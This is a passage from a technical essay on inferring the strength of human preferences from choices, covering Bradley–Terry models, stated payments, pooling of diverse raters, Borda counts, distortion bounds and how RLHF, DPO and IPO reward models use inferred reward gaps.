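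Whitfill and Slocum also argue, mistakenly, that the Bradley–Terry model implies that the payments should follow a logistic distribution. The real payments have a sharper peak and thinner tails, but the model's logistic curve describes how a person's choices vary when they compare the same two options repeatedly. It doesn't restrict how the gaps in value vary from one pair of options to another. The model could be true of customers both at a café whose drinks hardly differ and at one whose drinks differ enormously. A proper test would check whether people choose the better answer more often as the payment rises, and whether that increase follows the logistic curve.

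Their examples don't separate importance from visibility either. In a pair with a high payment of 6.34, the question was about common data structures, and the worse answer was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a payment of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and one was slightly more informative. The payments seem sensible, but people would surely also choose the better answer more often in the first pair.

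The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the ratios would not change, and the researchers rescaled each person's payments anyway. But the ratios would be distorted if people exaggerated more for serious subjects, for example by naming a large sum for medical accuracy because it seems responsible. Each training example also came from one person, and agreement between people on a small separate set was only about 67%. People earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

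Even real payments can depend on how easy a comparison is. Shubatt and Yang find that when people use a list of prices to value something that is hard to compare with money, their answers move towards the middle of the list. Suppose the list runs from £0 to £20, and two improvements are worth £2 and £18. If both answers move halfway to the middle, people will state £6 and £14, and the ratio between the two values will fall from 9 to about 2.3. People may also choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In experiments by Shubatt and Yang, these reversals disappeared on average when people valued the lotteries in probabilities instead of money. The people in the language-model study typed an amount, so no list could distort their answers, but they still had to compare a piece of text with a sum of money.

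### Training on stated payments

A better test of payments is whether they predict some other decision. Whitfill and Slocum tested this with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a person could judge each model as a whole. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a version that uses payments. The version with payments favoured the model that the person preferred, or one they thought equally good, in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%.

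This is their most convincing evidence, because people were making the kind of trade-off that the payments are supposed to settle. But DPO had only one choice per prompt, so the experiment compared payments with single choices rather than choice frequencies. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an existing reward model on the payments and treated its scores as the true values of the answers. DPO used only which answer was better, while the other method used the exact difference in score and achieved a 50% higher average reward. This shows how useful accurate information about the strength of preferences would be, but the payments people state for individual answers would be less exact than these scores.

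Finally, they trained language models on the real choices and payments:

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as another language model judged it | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
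| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern is consistent with payments directing training towards important differences and away from style. But most of these figures are close to the 50% expected by chance, and they come without margins of error. They also depend heavily on how close the trained model must stay to its starting point. With a looser setting, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the one trained on choices 50%. With a stricter setting, both did so only 34% of the time. Payments improved the two weighted measures at all three settings, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

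### Ways to rescue the inference

Adding intermediate options and summing the log-odds between neighbours can make the estimate worse. Suppose the trip lasts ten days, and the traveller can spend any number of them in Paris and the rest in Rome. Moving one day from Rome to Paris adds only 0.1 to the utility, but neighbouring trips are so similar that the distance between them is also 0.1. She therefore chooses the extra day in Paris 73.1% of the time, the same as when she compares ten days in Paris with ten in Rome. The direct comparison gives log-odds of 1, while the ten steps add up to 10, and dividing the same trip into twenty equal steps would give 20.

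Intermediate options work better when the observer uses them to find a point of indifference. In the model that divides by a distance, a frequency of 50% means the two options have equal utility, however hard they are to compare. The observer could offer people a choice between a safe medical answer with several spelling errors and a dangerous one with none, then add errors to the safe answer until people chose each half the time. If that happened at 40 errors, people would value the answer's safety as much as avoiding 40 spelling errors.

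This requires many choices, because the curve is shallow where comparisons are hard. For a given precision near indifference, the number of choices needed grows with the square of the distance between the options. The two cities are 20 times as far apart as the two Paris trips, so comparing them would take 400 times as many choices. The method also assumes that the fortieth error matters as much as the first, although forty errors might make the text hard to read. If people can't recognise the dangerous advice, their indifference point will reflect their ignorance, and so would their willingness to pay.

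Another option is to compare only differences of a similar kind, such as spelling errors with spelling errors and medical errors with medical errors. β is more likely to be constant within each kind, so the ratios of the gaps should be more reliable. But each kind then has its own scale, with no common unit, so the observer can't say how many spelling corrections are worth one medical correction, which is what the developer needed to know.

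The observer could also let β vary from pair to pair, but if it can vary freely, almost all the cardinal information is lost. He and Natenzon prove that such a model fits any frequencies that satisfy weak transitivity. This requires only that if a is chosen over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then a is chosen over c at least half the time. The observer could take any utilities in the right order and find values of β that reproduce the traveller's choices.

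An observer can recover some of that information by requiring the divisor to behave like a distance, so that the divisor for two options is never larger than the sum of the divisors between each of them and a third. If the curve is logistic, the traveller's three frequencies then require the bonus to be worth between 0.15 and 0.29 times the difference in value between Paris and Rome. The true figure is 0.2. But this range depends on the small difference between 73.1% and 76.9%, which would take about 2,900 choices for each of the two pairs to detect reliably. If the observer doesn't know the shape of the curve, any positive ratio would fit the frequencies.

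A more practical approach is to calculate the distance between options from their features. Shubatt and Yang do this for lotteries, delayed payments and goods with several features. Their model explains over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and in choices between delayed payments, and 70% in choices between goods. He and Natenzon (2024) give conditions under which choices between options with measurable features uniquely determine both value and distance.

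Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, modify the Bradley–Terry model so that people compare two options only on the features that stand out. They illustrate the need for this with judgments of how compact electoral districts are. People judged district A more compact than B 100% of the time and B more compact than C 67% of the time, but A more compact than C only 70% of the time. Their method recovers the weight people give each feature, provided the observer knows all the features and the rule for which ones people notice. That is feasible for the shape of a district but much harder for two answers to a medical question, where the observer would need to list everything that might make one answer better and know which of those things a reader was likely to miss.

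## When the choices come from many people

An observer who can't ask one person the same question a hundred times can ask a hundred people once each. Suppose 100 customers at a café each order once, and 80 choose coffee and 20 choose tea. Every customer may choose coffee 80% of the time. If they all err as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the log-odds of 1.386 then measure a preference they share. But the same orders could also come from 80 customers who always choose coffee and 20 who always choose tea. The 80% would then be only the share of customers who prefer coffee, and the observer would learn nothing about how strongly anyone prefers either drink, because none of these customers ever makes a mistake.

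The records would look the same in both cases, even with ten thousand more customers who each order once. A second order from each customer would help tell the cases apart. If everyone chooses coffee 80% of the time, independently on each visit, 68% of them will order the same drink twice (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 100% if nobody errs. This check can mislead when people remember their earlier order and repeat it to be consistent, since their mistakes then look like settled tastes.

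*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data. The customer's identity is one example. Another is the criterion people apply. If half of a panel judges answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and nobody records who used which criterion, the pooled choices mix two rankings. Even one person's choices can have a hidden context, such as whether she was tired when she made them.

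### A mild majority and a strong minority

In most real groups, people disagree with each other and also make mistakes. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with a β of 1, and that 60% prefer option a to option b by 2 units of utility, while 40% prefer b to a by 4.

| Group | Share of people | Utility of a minus utility of b | How often they choose a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
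| Prefer b | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |

Option b is better by 0.4 units on average, but people chose a in 53.6% of the pooled comparisons. A program that treated the data as one person's choices would estimate that this person prefers a by 0.14, so it would recommend the wrong option.

The cause is the shape of the link function, which is steepest at zero and flattens as the gap grows. Doubling a preference from 2 units to 4 raises the choice frequency only from 88.1% to 98.2%. Measured from 50%, the increase is from 38.1 points to 48.2, so a preference twice as strong has only 1.3 times the influence on the pooled result. The minority could not win however strong its preference was. Even if b were worth a million units more than a to the 40%, and they chose it every time, a would still win 52.8% of the pooled comparisons.

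Pooling does less harm when all the gaps are small, because the curve is almost straight near zero. If everyone's preference in this example were a tenth as strong, b would win 51.0% of the time. The café owner who wondered whether to make the coffee slightly stronger could rely on overall frequencies for the same reason.

Pooled choices also stop fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Bradley–Terry chooser can't generally represent a mixture of such choosers. Suppose half the customers prefer coffee to tea by 2 units and tea to cocoa by 2, and the other half have no preference among the three. In the pooled data, coffee beats tea 69.0% of the time and tea beats cocoa equally often. The model therefore predicts that coffee will beat cocoa 83.3% of the time, but coffee wins only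 74.1% of the time. An observer who ran the test with three options would reject the logistic curve, although every customer follows it.

### Borda counts

When no single set of utilities fits the pooled choices, a Bradley–Terry model can only fit them approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, and with every pair compared equally often, the fitted model ranks the options by their average win rate against the others. This average win rate is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

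The ranking by Borda count can differ from the ranking by average utility, even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose nobody errs, and all customers value tea at 3, cocoa at 2 and water at 1, while 60% of customers value coffee at 10 and the rest value it at 0.

| Drink | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 6 | 60% |
| Tea | 3 | 80% |
| Cocoa | 2 | 47% |
| Water | 1 | 13% |

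Coffee has twice the average utility of tea, and 60% of customers choose it over every other drink. Tea still has the higher Borda count, because everyone chooses it over cocoa and water. If people never err, a drink's count depends only on how many options each person ranks below it, so coffee's count would be the same whether coffee were worth 4 or 4,000 to the people who like it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. The information is a slight nuisance to them, but it may determine whether a poorer student can afford college. Training on the pooled comparisons would make the chatbot mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a method that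 gave extreme preferences their full weight could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

If people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, pooling does recover the ranking by average utility, except with some unusual distributions. The two examples above don't meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one option, coffee in one example and the grant in the other.

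People can also influence a Borda count by lying. If the coffee drinkers pretended to like water second best, cocoa third and tea least, tea's count would fall from 80% to 40% and coffee would come first with 60%. An observer who inferred strength of preference from the pooled data would then mistake the coffee drinkers' tactics for what people actually prefer.

The Borda count also depends on which comparisons the observer collects. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally common types of people who compare three answers, A, B and C. One type values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. The Borda count correctly ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the alternatives in the data, but it ranks A first when C makes up 4%. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct this.

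A Borda count can also favour an option that nobody likes very much. In another of their examples, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The remaining third value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33 and the medium one has 1, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others.

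To see how common such problems are, Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared among the alternatives could change the order of the Borda counts in 306 questions, and the top answer in 136. The survey answers were real, but the utilities were estimates for whole political groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. The calculation treats members of a group as having the same utilities and differing only through noise, so the estimates may reflect how many members prefer an answer rather than how strongly they prefer it.

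### Distortion

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility a method can lose. They divide the highest average utility any option offers by the average utility of what the method chooses. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any group of people. A distortion of 1 means the method always chooses the best option, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, its choice gives a third of the highest average utility. The ratio is meaningful only if utilities have a fixed zero, so Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1.

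Distortion is high when people vote without error, because such votes carry no information about the strength of their preferences. In the example with four drinks, suppose coffee is worth 1 to the people who like it, while tea, cocoa and water are worth 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001 to everyone. The votes don't change, so the Borda count still favours tea, but coffee's average utility is now 200 times tea's. Making the other three drinks worth even less would increase the ratio without limit. Other voting rules do better, but earlier research found that distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options, even for rules that use chance.

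An observer who sees a single Bradley–Terry chooser make repeated noisy choices can infer her utilities and always find her best option, so the distortion is 1. A ranking would also identify her best option, but the noise becomes valuable when the observer infers the utilities of every member of a group and adds them up, provided that all members have the same β.

Few datasets contain enough answers from each person for this. Pooled frequencies would still be enough if each person's probability of choosing an option rose in a straight line with its utility, because the average of the probabilities would then depend only on the average utilities. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier voting model that works this way: each person votes for an option with a probability equal to its utility, so the number of votes estimates the total utility. The logistic curve bends, and they prove that when each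 person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. This is the slope of the curve at a gap of zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1.

| β | How often a person chooses an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
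| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof uses a group like the mild majority and strong minority. With a β of 5, suppose that 4.8% of people value one special drink at 1 and every other drink at 0, while 95.2% value the special drink at 0 and the others at 0.02. Every pooled comparison between two drinks is then split 50–50. An observer could find the special drink only by luck, although its average utility of 0.048 is about 2.5 times that of any other drink. If each person answers two or more questions, an elaborate method might detect the minority from patterns in their answers, but Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for a wide range of voting rules, including the Borda count.

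Distortion therefore rises as people become more consistent, because their choices become more like error-free votes. If β were very low, almost no distortion would be possible, but people would choose nearly at random, so the observer would need far more answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO, the usual methods of training language models on comparisons, follow the Borda count if nothing limits how far training can change the model. For large β, their distortion is then at least about β, which is twice the lowest possible distortion, and at most proportional to β². Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and under that limit the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which almost all comparisons involve a popular answer that the original model hardly ever gives. To fit those comparisons, the learned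 utilities fit the comparison between the other two answers less well, although those two are the only answers the trained model can give often. If the observer's choice of pairs is lopsided enough, the distortion has no upper limit.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its pooled comparisons against any other mix the model could produce. It achieves the lowest possible distortion with or without the limit on training. It would choose coffee from the four drinks, because coffee beats each of the others. But it would also choose a in the group where 40% strongly prefer b, since the pooled frequencies favour a. All these bounds describe the worst possible group, so a typical group may lose much less.

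### Knowing who gave which answer

A united group whose members all prefer a by 0.14 would also choose it 53.6% of the time, just as that divided group does. Yet option a has the higher average utility in the united group, while b has the higher average utility in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous link function, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous choices, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved this for people who never err.

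Knowing which answers came from the same person helps, even without knowing who that person is. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how often one person would choose a over b twice. Subtracting the square of the overall frequency of choosing a gives the variance of the choice probability between people. If every customer in a café chooses coffee 80% of the time, the variance is 0.64 − 0.64, or zero. If 80% of customers always choose coffee and the rest never do, it is 0.8 − 0.64, or 0.16. Dividing the variance by the square of the link function's slope gives an estimate of how much people's utility gaps vary, which the program uses to correct for the link function's curvature.

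The conversion treats the curve as straight, so it is least accurate when people disagree strongly. In the group split 60–40, it would estimate the variance of the utility gap at about 3.1, when the true variance is 8.6. The correction can still be useful. In a simulation with three types of people, corrected DPO favoured the answers with the highest average utility, rather than the compromise between the types that ordinary DPO favoured.

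With more information, the observer can recover the average utility gap exactly. Suppose the types are equally common, and a panel with one member of each type compares a with b. The odds that all members choose a rather than all choose b are the product of their individual odds. The log-odds among unanimous panels are then the sum of the members' utility gaps, which is the average gap times the number of members. If three members of a five-person panel prefer a by 2 and the other two prefer b by 4, the sum is −2, so unanimous panels choose b 88.1% of the time. But this panel would be unanimous on only about one in 540 questions.

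Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains a model directly on such answers and reliably finds the best model must discard every disagreement. They tested the unanimous method on simulated people who liked long, short or medium-length answers. The learned utilities agreed with the true average in 93.9% of test cases, compared with 89.6% for ordinary pooling. But the researchers had resampled the simulated answers until all three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding disagreements. They suggest estimating each type's utilities separately and then averaging them, which uses the data more efficiently.

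### Comparing strength between people

Separate estimates avoid the distortion caused by the link function, but averaging them requires a common unit. Suppose Ann prefers coffee to tea by 1 unit and has a β of 4, while Ben prefers tea to coffee by 2 units and has a β of 0.5. Ann chooses coffee 98.2% of the time, and Ben chooses tea 73.1% of the time. An observer who sets β at 1 for both will infer a preference of 4 for Ann and 1 for Ben. If the observer can order only one drink for both, they will order coffee, although tea would give Ann and Ben more total utility. Ann appears to care more because she chooses more consistently, and her drink choices alone can't separate her β from the size of her preference.

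Averaging avoids the problem of the missing zero. An observer can't tell who is worst off, but adding a constant to all of Ben's utilities never changes which option has the highest average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, averages and other weighted sums are the only ways of combining utilities that always rank the options the same after such changes. Multiplying Ben's utilities by four can still change which option has the highest average.

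Money could serve as the unit. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study how an electricity grid could pay households to change when they use power, with each household's costs inferred from its choices. To measure a household's β, they suggest offering it the same arrangement at two payments. Dividing the other estimates by this β would express the household's costs in money.

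In practice, almost nobody would turn down the higher payment. As with dominated lotteries, people would make too few mistakes for a gap of that size, so the estimated β would be too high and the estimated costs too low. Landolt and colleagues point out that different arrangements with different payments would also work in principle, as the discounts on tea did. Even accurate amounts of money don't measure wellbeing, since a pound may matter much more to a poor household than to a rich one.

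Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, instead rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them up. Their utilities come from choices between lotteries. With Bradley–Terry utilities, this rescaling would make β cancel. But it assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone, including people who hardly care. When there are only two options, everyone's gap becomes 1 and the method becomes a majority vote, so a would beat b by 60% to 40%.

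### Noise as the common unit

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest difference a person can notice as the common unit. He wrote that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Psychologists typically define a just noticeable difference as one that a person detects 75% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, a frequency of 75% gives log-odds of 1.099, so this difference is 1.099/β units of the person's utility. Measuring everyone's preferences in just noticeable differences is therefore the same, up to a constant factor, as setting everyone's β to 1. A programmer may do that for convenience, but Edgeworth treated it as a principle about how much each person's pleasure should count.

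Yew-Kwang Ng derived this principle in 1975 from the axiom that a change is an improvement if at least half of a group notice that they are better off and nobody notices being worse off. If half the group instead gains just too little to notice and the other half loses just too little to notice, a continuity argument shows that the change must be neutral. Repeating such changes with different halves can cancel the effects on everyone except two people, one of whom has gained two units while the other has lost two. That exchange must also be neutral, whoever the two people are, so one person's unit counts as much as another's.

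Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, object that under Ng's axiom, it would be an improvement to take a cent from someone who doesn't notice and give it to someone who does. They start from the axiom that when a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person does, and should treat it as immaterial when that person can't tell the difference. A change that only just matters to one person must then only just matter to society, whoever that person is. They prove that society must therefore add up everyone's utilities after dividing each by that person's just noticeable difference, at least when changes come in whole steps of that size.

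They argue that the result matches common moral judgments. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while a healthy driver may not, so the disabled driver should get the nearer parking space. A poor person notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does, which supports progressive taxation.

Other cases count against the proposal, including one that Argenziano and Gilboa discuss themselves. Two people are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. One is a connoisseur who can detect many differences between the wines, while the other can detect few, so the rule gives the connoisseur the fine bottle. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur has a refined palate from being rich enough to drink good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the other person could learn to appreciate good wine too, and that a calculation covering several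 years might give that person some of it now.

Their reply works for people whose insensitivity would fade with experience, but Ben already cares about tea more than Ann cares about coffee. He chooses inconsistently because he orders while reading his phone. Dividing by his just noticeable difference would give his preference less weight because he was distracted. If the café asked him again after he had put the phone away, he would choose more consistently, and the same preference would count for more.

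## How reward models for language models use inferred strength

Developers of language models infer strength of preference from the choices of many people. They seldom ask anyone the same question twice or measure anyone's β. The inferred strengths still matter because developers weigh each gain in reward against a penalty for changing the model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

People read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. The developer then trains a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model, usually with β set to 1. For a single choice, this means making the following quantity as small as possible, where σ is the logistic curve:

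−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Developers later applied it to text. They usually pool many people's choices, so the reward model fits an average rater, who may not match any real rater (*PEBS*, 2026).

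In the last step, the developer trains the language model to maximise:

average reward − λ × (departure from the starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. For each response, take the ratio of its current probability to its starting probability; the divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses the model now gives. Penalizing the divergence stops training from replacing fluent, varied text with whatever scores highest.

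### Where the size of the gap enters

Suppose the trained model shifts a little probability from response b to response a. It gains the difference in reward, but it also pays λ times the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability. At the optimum, the gain and the cost are equal. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper they first released in 2023, give the resulting formula:

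odds of a against b after training = starting odds × exp((r(a) − r(b))/λ)

If people choose a over b 80% of the time, the fitted gap is 1.386. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a over b by 4 when λ is 1, and by about a million (4¹⁰) when λ is 0.1. The last column of the table is for a starting model that gave b a thousand times as often as a.

| People choose a | Odds multiplied by (λ = 1) | Odds multiplied by (λ = 0.1) | How often the trained model gives a rather than b (λ = 0.1) |
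|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 58 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 4 | 1 million | 99.9% |
| 95% | 19 | 6 trillion | almost 100% |

If the starting model gives both responses equally often and λ is 0.1, even a 60% preference leads the trained model to give the preferred response, a, 98% of the time. The size of the gap matters more when the starting model rarely gives the better response. In the table, such a response stays rare after training if the preference for it is mild, but becomes the usual one if the preference is stronger.

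With equal starting odds and a λ of 1, the model would give each of the two responses as often as people choose it. Pitis proves that a chooser who maximises reward plus a bonus for variety, weighted by 1/β, is Boltzmann-rational. A model trained from equal starting odds with a λ of 0.1 is such a chooser with a β of 10. This is ten times the β of the people whose choices it learned from, so it picks the higher-reward response more consistently than they do.

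The formula depends only on the ratio of the rewards to λ, so doubling both changes nothing. A developer who tries several values of λ and keeps the best therefore doesn't need to know β. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a constant standard deviation, which discarded the overall scale.

Adjusting λ can't correct for a β that varies between prompts, because the same λ applies to all of them. Suppose two improvements are each worth 1 unit, but people judge the first with a β of 0.5 and the second with a β of 2. With a λ of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first improvement by about 150 and the odds of the second by about 500 million.

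### Unanimous labels

If everyone chooses a over b, no finite reward gap fits best, so training keeps widening the gap. Azar and colleagues point out that the penalty then stops restraining the model. An infinite gap divided by any λ is still infinite, so the best model never gives b, however large a λ the developer chose to keep it close to its starting point.

Unanimity is common when each pair has few labels. If people would choose a response 80% of the time and the developer asks three of them, all three will choose it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every pair is unanimous.

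Azar and colleagues showed this problem in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. Their example had three possible responses and one recorded choice for each pair. The first response was chosen over both others, and the second was chosen over the third. DPO put almost all the probability on the first response at every λ they tried.

Training a separate reward model may offer some protection against infinite rewards, because developers don't let the model fit the choices perfectly. For example, Christiano and colleagues held back part of their data and adjusted a penalty on the network's weights so that its error on those data stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on the rest. This keeps the rewards finite, but the size of a gap learned from unanimous choices then depends partly on how tightly the developer limited the fit, which is unrelated to how much anyone preferred the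 response.

### Replacing log-odds with frequencies

Log-odds magnify small differences between frequencies near 100%. Raising a frequency from 98% to 99.5% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 80%. Azar and colleagues therefore propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses the choice frequency itself instead. A response's score is its average chance of beating a response drawn from the comparison data, so no score can exceed 1.

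Suppose the data contain two responses, *a* and *b*, equally often, and people always prefer *a*. Half the time *a* is compared with a copy of itself, which counts as half a win, and the other half it is compared with *b* and wins. Its score is therefore 0.75 and the score of *b* is 0.25, a gap of 0.5. If the starting model produces the two equally often, the trained model produces *a* 62% of the time when λ is 1 and 99.3% of the time when λ is 0.1. The developer can again use λ to control how far the model moves from the starting model.

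The drawback is that IPO ignores most differences between strong preferences. With two responses, the gap between their scores is the choice frequency minus one half. An 80% preference gives a gap of 0.3 and a unanimous one gives 0.5, only 1.67 times as much. Frequencies of 99% and 99.99% give gaps of 0.49 and 0.4999, although the second has twice the log-odds of the first. This is reasonable if the developer can't measure such frequencies accurately, but a developer who can would be discarding evidence.

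Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on tiny artificial problems, and one of their results is puzzling. Among four responses, DPO favoured one that beat another 99% of the time but usually lost to the remaining two, while IPO favoured one that beat each of the others 75% of the time. If every pair is equally common in the data, a fully fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by average win rate, which is 75% for the response IPO favoured and about 50% for the one DPO favoured. The two methods should then rank the responses in the same order and differ only in the sizes of the gaps.

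According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a version of IPO that gathers new comparisons during training is equivalent to an algorithm for Nash learning from human feedback. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each moves from its starting probability. Suppose two responses each start at 10%, and IPO requires the odds between them to rise to 148. Probabilities of 1% and 0.007% satisfy this, leaving the other 99% for responses that nobody compared. Azar and colleagues themselves prove a version of this, showing that infinitely many models fit equally well if the data omit some responses entirely.

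### One label per pair

Most preference datasets record only one choice for each pair of responses, so they do not show how often people would choose one response over the other. Most also lack stated payments and usable response times, which could indicate how strong a preference is. The reward model therefore has to infer the choice frequency by generalising across similar pairs.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of explanations. The two explanations in each pair are much the same, except that one includes a worked example. People choose the one with the example in 800 pairs. A network that can't memorise individual pairs fits these choices best by adding 1.386 to the reward of any explanation with an example, as if the 1,000 single choices were one choice repeated 1,000 times.

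This works if the true frequency is about 80% in every pair. It fails if examples improve the response in 800 pairs, where everyone would choose them, and make it worse in the other 200, where nobody would. The 80% is then the share of prompts that benefit from an example. If the network could distinguish the two kinds of prompt, the choices within each kind would be unanimous, and the gaps would again grow without limit. The inferred strength therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as alike.

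Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns the true choice probabilities if some setting of the network can reproduce them, but only for the kinds of pair that appear in the data. If no setting can, it learns the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

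Their results also show that a Bradley–Terry model can perfectly fit comparisons in which nobody made a choice, and so nobody made an error. Some developers produce comparisons automatically, taking the "winner" from a good text generator and the "loser" from a bad one. If the two responses are drawn independently for each prompt, the Bradley–Terry model always fits. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good generator's probability of producing it and the bad generator's.

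Suppose the good generator opens with a friendly greeting 40% of the time and the bad one 10% of the time, and they are otherwise identical. When only one response in a pair has a greeting, that response wins six times in seven (0.4 × 0.9 against 0.6 × 0.1). The reward model learns to add 1.79, the natural log of 6, to the reward for a greeting. This number measures how well greetings distinguish the two generators, and it would be the same even if nobody cared about greetings.

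### Setting the noise

Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry model by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. They reasoned that people make some errors however large the difference in reward. The highest possible choice frequency is then 95%, as it was for the café customer who ordered at random on one morning in ten. Frequencies just below 95% imply much larger reward gaps than they would under the plain logistic curve.

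The adjustment makes the model less sensitive to a single careless answer, since every answer is at least 5% likely. But rewards can still grow without limit, and they now do so at a lower choice frequency, because any frequency of 95% or more implies an infinite gap. The reward model therefore still needs some other limit on rewards.

Christiano and colleagues also let people say that two clips were equally good, and counted this as half a choice for each. People could then express indifference in a single answer, but not a mild preference.

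In simulations, researchers can choose β. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), which studies how to select the most useful questions, sets β so that about 95% of simulated answers agree with the true reward. The required β depends on the task, and is higher when many comparisons are close than when the gaps are large. For real people, Ghosal and colleagues' calibration method estimates β separately for each type of feedback, but it treats every comparison by the same person as equally reliable.

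### Changing β for each comparison

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. They ask a language model to judge the probability D that the response a person chose reflects a cognitive bias, such as sticking too closely to a first estimate. They then set:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how steeply it falls. Choices that appear biased get a β near 0, and choices that appear sound get a β near 1.

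They tested this on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases, pairing a correct answer with a biased one for each question. The researchers simulated people's choices between the two, picking the biased answer three times as often as the correct one, and then trained a reward model and a language model on the results.

| How the language model was trained | Correct answers on the larger collection |
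|---|---|
| No training on the comparisons | 42.4% |
| The same β for every comparison | About 1.7% |
| β adjusted for each comparison | 67.6% |

A constant β was bound to fail because, if 75% of choices favour the biased answer, every positive β gives that answer the higher reward. On the smaller collection, adjusting β raised the share of correct answers from about 10% to 49.2%, but that test had only 21 questions.

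The adjusted β works as a weight on the evidence and no longer describes how a person chooses. Suppose the three biased choices each get a β of 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.9. The best fit scores the correct answer 1.68 higher than the biased one, although most choices went the other way. At that gap, the formula gives the correct answer an 82% chance of being chosen and the biased answer a 46% chance. These add up to 128% because β depends on which answer the person has already picked. The learned gap therefore reflects the judge's opinion as well as the choice frequency.

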